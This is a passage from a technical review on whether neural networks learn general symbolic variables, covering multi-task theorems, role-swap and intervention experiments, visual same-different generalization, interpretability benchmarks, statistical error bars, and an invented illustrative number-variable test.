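Vafidis and colleagues tested their theorem on recurrent networks and small transformers. After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear readout of the hidden quantities to points from three of the four quadrants, then tested it on the held-out quadrant. For two quantities, recurrent networks had a median R² of 0.96 in the held-out quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the readout was fitted to all four.

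Results were poor when there were fewer tasks than hidden quantities and improved once there were at least as many. In recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt when there were few hidden quantities and more gradual when there were many. Transformers did almost perfectly as soon as the number of tasks matched the number of quantities.

More noise in training also helped. With strong noise, three tasks gave readouts as good as twelve tasks did with weaker noise, although the networks' accuracy on the tasks fell to the low 90s. The number of tasks a network needs therefore depends partly on how much each one reveals about distance.

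The data have to vary too. The readouts still worked well on uncorrelated points when the correlation between x and y in training was as high as 0.97, but they got sharply worse when it was perfect. If two quantities always move together, no set of tasks can separate them, just as Marcus's copying network could not learn how to handle a final 1 from training strings that never ended in 1.

One experiment shows that spanning tasks are not always enough. The researchers trained a recurrent network to output either which of two quantities was larger or whether their sum was positive. A cue indicated the current task. The two tasks' decision boundaries cross at right angles, so the tasks span the plane. But the network used a separate region of its hidden states for each task and encoded only what that task required, apparently the difference in one region and the sum in the other, so no readout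 could recover both quantities. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the network computes its outputs for every task from the same hidden state.

This could matter for language models, which often get one question at a time, but it may not be a serious obstacle. In another experiment, the team alternated between batches of straight-line tasks and batches of tasks that depended on the product of x and y. Each batch required many answers at once, and the readout's R² in the unfamiliar quarter was 0.94. The team also argues that predicting the next word resembles their setting, since many predictions depend on the same underlying meaning. All these experiments used readouts rather than swaps, so they don't show how the networks would respond if someone changed x but not y.

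### Categories instead of quantities

Many symbolic variables hold categories, such as "red" or "circle", rather than points on a scale. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) extended the argument to this case. Its main setting has five hidden variables with five categories each. Writing each variable as five numbers, with a 1 for the current category and 0 for the others, gives 25 numbers in all.

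The network's second-to-last layer has the same form, with five groups of five neurons. In each group, the most active neuron is set to 1 and the rest to 0 (winner-take-all). In each task, the network must estimate the probability that an item came from one of two sources in which the categories have different frequencies. The correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the 25 numbers, so each task again corresponds to a row of coefficients.

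The theorem assumes that the matrix of coefficients has full rank and that the network gives the right probability for every possible item. Each group of neurons must then represent exactly one variable, and each neuron in the group must represent one category. Only the order of the groups and neurons is arbitrary. This follows because the tasks make the true 25 numbers a linear function of the 25 neurons, and a linear function can turn one set of "one out of five" codes into another only by relabelling them. The proof covers variables that all have the same number of categories.

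The team then varied the number of tasks, with five training runs for each number.

| Number of tasks | Runs that solved every task almost perfectly | Of these, runs with a symbolic code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 of 5 for each number | – |
| 20 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 of 5 | 3 |

The theorem's full-rank condition requires at least 25 tasks, but 20 should be enough here because the five numbers for each variable always add up to 1. Any four of them determine the fifth, so the 25 numbers contain only 5 × 4 = 20 independent ones, which 20 tasks with random coefficients can determine. Gutheil and colleagues instead take the success with 20 as a sign that fewer tasks can be enough in some settings.

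The results for fewer than 20 tasks are weak evidence about which codes are possible, because no network solved those tasks well enough to meet the theorem's assumption. The standard was strict, requiring an average error below one in a million. One run with 15 tasks missed it with an error of 0.0002. Even with 20 or more tasks, only 8 of 15 runs succeeded. The theorem describes what a perfect solution must look like but doesn't cover how often training will find one.

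The symbolic codes made new tasks easier to learn. In a setting with 30 categories and 5,400 possible combinations, a classifier that used the symbolic code reached an AUC of 0.993 after 100 examples of a new task of the same general type, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the network's original inputs reached only 0.973 after 4,400 examples. On pictures of coloured shapes, the method produced a complete symbolic code for all 29 categories in three of five runs after training on 50 tasks.

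Much of this result comes from the design of the network. A layer that can activate only one neuron per group is already close to a symbolic code, and in the main setting it had the right number of groups and neurons. When the team tried softer versions of winner-take-all, which let several neurons be partly active, the outputs became too blurred for a symbolic code. The study shows that varied tasks can determine what the built-in groups represent, but not that they would create such groups in an ordinary network.

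### Learning a rule for any token

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained ordinary transformers from scratch and looked for slots that nobody had built in. Each input has three example tokens followed by two new ones, and the network has to add a third that completes the same pattern. The answer to "fox cup fox, pen sky" is "pen" (pattern ABA), and the answer to "fox cup cup, pen sky" is "sky" (pattern ABB). In the main version, any token can fill any position, so the network can't infer the pattern from which tokens appear.

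The third token reveals the pattern, since it plays role A in one case and role B in the other. To find out whether the network represents this role separately from the token, Li and Webb performed a role swap:

1. Record the hidden states at the third token for 1,000 ABA inputs, and average them at every layer.
2. Do the same for 1,000 ABB inputs made from the same tokens.
3. Give the network a new ABA input. At the third token, subtract the ABA average and add the ABB average.
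4. Check whether the answer changes from "pen" to "sky". For ABB inputs, make the opposite change.

The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the answer changes as predicted. It resembles IIA, but the change made to the network comes from an average over many tokens instead of a single source input. One fixed change can work for every token only if the network marks the role in much the same way whatever token fills it, as a symbolic variable requires.

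The table shows how the flip rate depended on four kinds of variety in training.

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All tokens: near 0% | No tokens: 98% |

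The result for the number of examples is the least informative, because networks trained on few examples hadn't learned to solve new problems at all. The other results are more interesting because the networks answered correctly in the ordinary test but still failed the role swap.

The clearest case is the last row, where every token was tied to a role. Half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could recognize the rule from the third token's identity without comparing it with the other two. Accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that former A tokens appeared only as B and vice versa. Networks trained on fully tied tokens failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed it with a much larger one.

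That success involved items in roles they never had in training, a kind of generalization that Marcus's network failed at. The training data contained no direct evidence that a token could change roles. Presumably, once there were thousands of tokens, comparing them was easier to learn than memorizing each one's role.

The effect of adding rules is harder to interpret because the number of rules, the length of the examples and the number of roles all increased together. The two-rule networks were given three-token examples, while the ten-rule networks were given five-token patterns such as ABABA, ABCBA and AABBA. We therefore can't be certain that the number of rules alone caused the jump from 5% to 95%. In the two-rule task, the role swap also can't distinguish a variable for the token's role from a switch that selects one of two rules, because "the third token plays A" and "the rule is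 ABA" are always true together.

### Training time, size and design

These flip rates also depend on how long a network has trained. In the comparisons of vocabularies and rules, Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. These networks apparently started with a solution based on the statistics of individual tokens and later replaced it with a more general one.

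Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, the standard network of about 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and it took about 6.5 times as long for the flip rate to rise. A network with about half a million weights already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off, though it took more steps to reach that point. Li and Webb suggest that the small network had too little capacity for the statistical solution. More capacity may therefore delay a general solution when the data have little variety.

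The design of the network had little effect on the flip rate. Li and Webb changed three features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, one at a time. Two of the altered designs still had a flip rate of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%. They then removed attention and trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which takes in all the tokens at once. With 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. It also responded to tied tokens and vocabulary size much as the transformer did. How it carries out the task internally is unknown.

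A different task gave similar results. The input assigns attributes to two entities and then names one of them, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". A swap should make the network answer with the other entity's attribute. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of 5 and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary tested. When every token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell to 44% rather than zero. The multilayer perceptron again reached 100%.

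Even the most varied training did not reproduce everything Yang et al. found in large language models. The small transformers developed attention heads that identify the role of a token, but not the other two types of head that large models use to apply a rule to new items. Instead, the small models applied the rule by gradually rotating the hidden state across the layers. Li and Webb think the other heads may appear only if training includes more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

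### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Some systems learn to act rather than answer questions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. A world model here gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The agent can always observe the state, so the question is whether it has learned what its actions do.

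The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities must stay the same over time. A goal consists of up to n steps in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If n is greater than 1, one can then estimate each probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

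$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

As a simplified example, suppose that pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability, and that an agent can choose between two goals for ten pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A capable agent picks the likelier goal. If the true probability is 0.7, it should choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. The point where it switches shows that the door opens about 7 times in 10. Deeper goals, which involve more pushes, give a more precise estimate.

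The theorem's condition covers a huge range of goals, all those up to depth n, but its proof uses only a small set of n either-or goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that solving some sets of simple tasks requires enough knowledge to solve, in principle, any task in the same environment.

However, depth is essential. The team also proved that one learns nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach with its next action, because the same behaviour can be perfect whatever the probability of a particular outcome. Adding more goals of this type would therefore not help.

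In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals, falling roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

As with the theorem about noisy inputs, the evidence comes entirely from outputs. Richens and colleagues say their result proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The result also doesn't locate the world model inside the network, so it doesn't identify a subspace that researchers could swap.

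### Why there is no universal number

In all three theorems, the tasks must distinguish every pair of situations that a later task might treat differently. Each new task helps only if it depends on something the earlier tasks didn't determine. The theorems also require perfect or consistently good performance, because a network that gets many answers wrong may have failed the tasks that would have forced it to learn more.

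The number of tasks needed then depends on what there is to learn. Two tasks are enough for two quantities, and 20 are enough for five variables with five categories each. For an agent, the number depends on the precision required. If the agent is as good as possible and the true probability is 0.5, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 for goals of depth 201. Lowering that limit to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001.

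Ordinary training makes the number even less predictable. With the same 100 tokens and two rules, the flip rate was low at first and much higher after longer training. The result also depends on what one wants to know about the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an experiment in which tiny networks learned between one and six logic gates at once, all with the same two inputs. The number of explanations that fitted a network fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no significant further change. An explanation here is an algorithm together with its location in the network, so the same algorithm can count more than once. Adding tasks beyond four gates may not narrow the explanations of such a network any further, but this threshold differs from the one at which its hidden state must contain both inputs.

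In all these studies, researchers knew the hidden quantities because they had chosen them. Nobody has a list of the hidden quantities for ordinary text, and this is the largest obstacle to a general rule. Vafidis and colleagues add that the list depends on the tasks, since richer tasks can reveal finer distinctions. If every question about fruit concerns ripeness or size, two quantities may be enough. Questions about flavour would add a third, and more questions about ripeness or size could not replace them.

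## How to design a test over a family of tasks

Suppose a network has learned to classify two shapes as the same or different. We might want to know whether it could use what it learned to decide if two pairs of shapes show the same relation. We can't pose this question to the network, because its input has no place for a question and its only output is the probability of "same".

To get around this obstacle, researchers can train a separate network on each task and compare the networks, adapt one network to new tasks, or study a model that already does many tasks.

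### Three ways to ask a network something new

Training separate networks gives the most control, because the researcher chooses all of each network's training data. Comparing the networks shows which tasks a given design can learn. With a method such as model alignment search, the comparison can also show whether two networks represent a value in the same way, but it can't show that a single network would reuse a variable across tasks.

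Adapting a network puts both tasks into one set of weights, as in the inductive bias probe. But the extra training may create the variable, erase it or bypass it. A more cautious test freezes the network and trains only a simple readout. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). A linear readout of CLIP's hidden states classified pairs of unfamiliar objects as same or different with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of picture. The information was therefore present in CLIP before any training on the task, though the readout doesn't show that CLIP uses it.

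If a model already does many tasks, researchers can move values directly from one task to another without training it further. Only this approach can show, without first changing the network, that it uses the same variable in several tasks. But researchers rarely know what was in the model's training data, so they can't be sure that any task is new to it.

Such a model may also have more than one way to do the same task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample pictures with a common pattern, such as small-large-small. The models then chose between a picture of new objects in the same pattern and a picture of the sample objects in a different pattern. In Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, three attention heads were necessary for this task only when the model answered directly. When the researchers disabled those heads, its direct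 answers fell to chance, but it still chose the matching pattern every time if it wrote out its reasoning first.

A small network can also learn several tasks from the start, with a cue that indicates the current one. The researcher then knows all the training data and can still move values between tasks, but has to leave some tasks out of training to test the network on new ones.

### New shapes and new kinds of shape

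Researchers can widen a test by adding unseen values, unseen combinations, a new surface form, new operations on the same variable, or tasks that should not need the variable. Work on visual same-different judgement shows that the conclusion can depend heavily on which of these they add.

The early results came from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that these networks struggled with the problems about sameness in a set of 23 visual puzzles, and solved such tasks by memorizing examples. Later researchers found that much deeper networks could judge new shapes correctly, but the researchers drew those shapes by the same method as the training shapes, so they tested only unseen values.

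Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained 50-layer networks to judge whether two irregular outlines were the same, then tested the same rule on nine other kinds of shape. They measured AUC, the chance that a network rates a random "same" pair as more alike than a random "different" pair. The best version scored above 0.9 on new outlines of the original kind and above 0.8 on polygons and open outlines, which look similar to the originals. It scored 0.7 or less on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and a set of bent lines, where guessing gives 0.5.

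Training on more varied shapes improved some scores but not others. Puebla and Bowers trained networks on every kind of shape but one, then tested them on the missing kind. Most scores improved, but those for bent lines remained poor. They then trained networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four more. One new kind added a horizontal stroke to the familiar bent lines, turning each into a pair of connected squares. The networks called many pairs of these shapes "same" when they were different.

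The same networks had also learned to classify whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one, almost perfectly on every kind of shape. This control shows that the networks could locate the objects in the new pictures, but not that they could detect the small details that made two objects different, since judging position doesn't require those details.

Tartaglini and colleagues found that a convolutional network and a vision transformer both performed at chance on new outlines without pretraining, but were nearly perfect with CLIP pretraining. The next table shows the vision transformer's median accuracy over five runs on four kinds of picture, after fine-tuning on one of them.

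| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network in the last row would appear to have learned sameness if it were tested only on coloured shapes, but it does no better than chance on outlines. The network in the first row passes every test, and it reached 80% to 90% accuracy on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object differ in angle and lighting. But one of its five training runs did much worse than the others, so its success depends partly on luck.

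Success on these pictures did not fully carry over to other shapes either. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024), a CLIP vision transformer trained on outlines averaged only 72.7% over 13 other kinds of shape. Puebla and Bowers point out that Tartaglini and colleagues had left out four kinds that were among the hardest. Most of the shapes in the 2024 study also had lines one pixel wide, whereas Tartaglini and colleagues had thickened their outlines to three pixels. The claim that a network "generalizes to new images" is therefore too vague to be right or wrong until someone lists the images.

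The training method matters as well as the data. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks on ten kinds of shape. With ordinary training, most performed at chance even on the kinds they had trained on. The researchers then used the same pictures for meta-learning, in which each test begins with four to ten labelled examples of the shapes in question. A six-layer network reached about 95% or more on most kinds left out of training, though arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes were still the hardest. Puebla and Bowers gave their networks no such examples, so the scores are not directly comparable.

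### New combinations

In the coloured, textured set, two objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three. A network could therefore learn to compare only colours and still make few mistakes. Tartaglini and colleagues tested for this by mixing the features, so that two objects might share a colour but not a shape.

Researchers can write down what each possible rule predicts before looking at the results. The next table lists these predictions for four mixtures, along with the share of pairs that two networks trained on the coloured set classified as "same".

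| What the two objects share | Rule: everything must match | Rule: colour must match | Vision transformer, no pretraining | Vision transformer, CLIP pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| Colour only | 0% | 100% | 86% | 12% |
| Colour and texture | 0% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Colour, texture and shape | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The network without pretraining was 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs but had learned something close to "same colour". The CLIP network was 100% accurate and largely ignored shape when colour and texture matched. Both behaviours were consistent with the training data, which contained no pairs that matched in some features but not others. When the researchers painted all the training shapes grey, the CLIP network learned to compare shapes. Of the pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape, it then classified only 2% as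 "same".

This is also a good example to follow when testing internal variables. The most useful inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different results, and ordinary test data may not contain any.

### New operations on the same variable

If a network has a variable for "these two match", it should be able to use that variable in more than one calculation. Puebla and Bowers built four tasks that involve matching, based on Premack's work on primates. They trained separate networks for each task and tested them on 13 new kinds of shape. The table shows the average accuracy of three designs, where guessing gives 50%. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. GAMR moves its attention from object to object and stores what it finds in a memory.

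| Task | ResNet-50 | GAMR | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two shapes matches a third? | 65.1% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| Are two shapes the same? | 68.9% | 79.8% | 72.7% |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 66.3% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| Which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third? | 62.6% | 69.2% | 70.7% |

GAMR's advantage shrinks as the tasks require more comparisons between relations. Two other designs did well on the first task but could not learn the last two at all, so testing only the first would have made them seem much more capable than they were.

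Puebla and Bowers describe a result that comes closer to showing reuse within one network. Vaishnav and Serre trained GAMR to judge whether two shapes were the same, then tested it, with no further training, on whether four shapes formed two identical pairs. It scored 84.91%. This is behavioural evidence of reuse, but showing that the network used the same variable in both tasks would require a swap.

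Minegishi and colleagues looked for heads that a model reuses across tasks. Disabling the three heads most important for matching patterns also reduced Gemma's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, more than disabling three random heads did. Random heads are a weak control because most heads have little effect on anything. The researchers had found the three heads by comparing runs in which the matching picture was A with runs in which it was B. This method would also have selected a head that merely carried the letter of the answer. A better control would be three heads that are equally important for a task that doesn't involve relations.

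### Tasks that should not need the variable

The final way to widen a test is to include questions whose answers should stay the same after a swap, because a swap that changes every answer will also change the one it was supposed to change.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) gives a simple example. Its small models learned to recognize which of two objects was on the left, even for pairs that never appeared together in training. Removing position information from the image network reduced accuracy on these new pairs to 50%, but the model could still recognize which two objects were present, so the damage was specific to the question that depends on position.

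*RAVEL (2024)* turned this idea into a benchmark for methods meant to find variables in language models. Its tasks concern attributes of the same thing, such as the country a city is in and the language its people speak. *SAEBench (2025)*, a later benchmark that adopts the test, explains the scoring with Paris and Tokyo. The experimenter moves the supposed "country" part of Tokyo's hidden state into a run about Paris. The cause score measures how often the model now places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often the model's other answers stay the same, such as that people in Paris speak French. The final score averages the two.

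Averaging the cause and isolation scores penalizes two easy ways to cheat. A method that moves Tokyo's entire hidden state might get 100% for cause and 0% for isolation, while a method that moves nothing gets 0% for cause and 100% for isolation, so both average 50%. Any report should include both scores, because the average doesn't show which one was low.

The benchmark paper compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B, an early open model from Meta. The best was a version of distributed alignment search with a multi-task training objective. The comparison ranks methods for finding variables, but it doesn't establish that the model uses one "country" variable for every question about countries. Establishing that would also require questions that use the country in different ways, such as asking for its capital or whether two cities are in the same country.

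### Guarding against luck and hindsight

Untrained copies and rival algorithms remain useful controls in a test over a family of tasks, but researchers also need to fix their predictions in advance. With 36 candidates and a 5% chance of a false success for each, they should expect about two successes by chance alone.

Other studies could copy how Shan's transfer test deals with this. Candidates on which Qwen was too inaccurate to run the test stayed in the statistical correction and counted as failures, so leaving them untested couldn't make the remaining results look better. The controls included random changes and, for each real swap, four "empty" swaps that ran the same software without altering the hidden state. If an empty swap had changed the answer, the fault would have been in the code.

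A score such as IIA is an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and it is incomplete unless both are reported (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped a random selection of these units between images and compared the simplified network with the original. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%, and each figure is correct for its own distribution of interventions.

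The next step is to add error bars. If the researcher decides on the number of tests n beforehand, then the measured score will be within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 64 tests to confirm that the simplified network's agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a simpler version.

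Researchers often want to sample more test cases from areas where they have already found failures. They can do this without biasing the score if they reduce the weight of those cases in proportion to the over-sampling. In Asiaee's experiments, this sometimes helped expose poor explanations but made good ones slower to confirm.

None of this shows that the score measures the right thing. As Asiaee says, the method reliably estimates a stated quantity but can't establish whether the proposed algorithm is the correct one. The error bars also cover only the inputs and interventions in the stated distributions, so testing a thousand more addition problems would provide no evidence about subtraction.

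### An illustration: testing for a general number variable

The following invented experiment shows how these parts fit together. It tests the claim that a network has a general number variable N, using a family of four tasks: matching a quantity, comparing it with another number, adding to it and finding a remainder.

The network receives between 1 and 20 objects, followed by a cue that specifies the task. Because the cue comes last, the network can't form a different hidden state for each task while it processes the objects. A swap just before the cue also can't transfer a finished answer, because the task hasn't been specified yet. Blank tokens scattered among the objects prevent the input length from revealing how many objects there are.

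1. Train five networks from different random weights on all four tasks, plus a control task of naming the last object's colour. Check that they answer accurately.
2. Write down the rival explanations, what each one predicts and what score counts as a success.
3. Search for N with a rotation, using only the matching task and leaving out some of the quantities.
4. Fix the subspace that the search finds. Swap its contents in all five tasks, including the quantities left out.
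5. Repeat the search on untrained copies of the networks.

Suppose the base input has 7 objects, the last of which is blue, and the source has 10. The table shows the answer before the swap and the answers that three explanations predict after it.

| Task | Before | One number variable | Separate code for remainders | Rough sense of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give one response per object | 7 | 10 | 10 | About 10 |
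| Is the number greater than 8? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| Add 5 | 12 | 15 | 15 | About 15 |
| Remainder after dividing by 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Unpredictable |
| Colour of the last object | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The choice of source matters because some swaps shouldn't change the answer. With 11 objects instead of 10, the remainder would be 3 before and after the swap, so the result couldn't distinguish a single number variable from a separate code for remainders. Similarly, moving a 5 into the comparison task should leave the answer at "no". Swaps that should change the answer need a separate score, because otherwise a network that ignores the swap will appear to succeed.

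Each pattern of results would support a different claim.

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Only matching works | The network has a counter for producing responses |
| Matching, comparing and adding work, but the remainder stays at 3 | A number variable serves three tasks, and the network works out remainders separately |
| Comparing works, matching and adding come close, and remainders are erratic | The network has a rough sense of size |
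| All four work and the colour stays the same | A number variable serves these four tasks for quantities from 1 to 20 |
| All four work but the colour changes too | The subspace holds more than the number, perhaps most of the input |
| All four work, but only for quantities used in the search | The search found a code for familiar quantities, not a variable |
| The search works equally well on untrained copies | The map may be doing the work, so no claim about what training produced |

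A failed swap supports no conclusion about remainders if the network often gets them wrong anyway, or if even the matching swaps fail.

Success on all four tasks would still only cover tasks the network was trained on. One could then freeze the network and train only a new cue for a new question, such as whether the number is even. If the network uses the same number variable to answer it, the same swap should control the new answer. A network trained only on colours would provide a baseline for how well the new cue could work without a number variable.

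### How far a finite family can support a claim

Suppose the swaps succeed 98% of the time for matching, 95% for comparing, 92% for adding and 35% for remainders. The average is 80%, and with enough swaps the margin of error for each task could be 1 point. Even so, we could predict little about a fifth task. If we treat the four tasks as a random sample from a larger family, the usual 95% interval for the family's average runs from about 32% to 100%. More swaps would barely narrow it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. Reporting all four scores is more informative than reporting their average.

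Even four perfect scores would not establish that the variable works across the family. If it worked for only half the tasks, it would still work for all four tasks in a random sample one time in 16. Concluding with 95% confidence that it works for at least 95% of the family would require 59 successes in 59 random draws. But researchers almost never draw tasks at random. They choose tasks that are easy to build or that they expect to be revealing, so even 59 successes might not represent the rest of the family.

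No finite set of tasks can prove generality, because for any list of tasks there could be a network that passes all of them and fails the next. Better statistics can't solve this problem, because they apply only to a family of tasks that somebody has already defined.

The usual reply is to claim less. A researcher can state the family in advance, for instance "remainders after division by any number from 2 to 50, for quantities up to 20", draw tasks from it and limit the conclusion to it. Shan, for example, claims transfer only for one change of operation, one prompt wording, one version of one model and two of its layers. Such a narrow claim is easy to defend but may be of little interest. A family is more interesting when its tasks differ in ways that could plausibly stop the variable from working.

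A limited claim can still be a claim about a symbolic variable. Variables in ordinary programs have limits too. An 8-bit counter, for example, can't go above 255. We trust the counter without testing it in every calculation that might use it, because we can read the code and see that each operation uses it in the same way. Researchers can't yet read most networks like that, so their conclusions have to depend more on the range of tasks they have tested.
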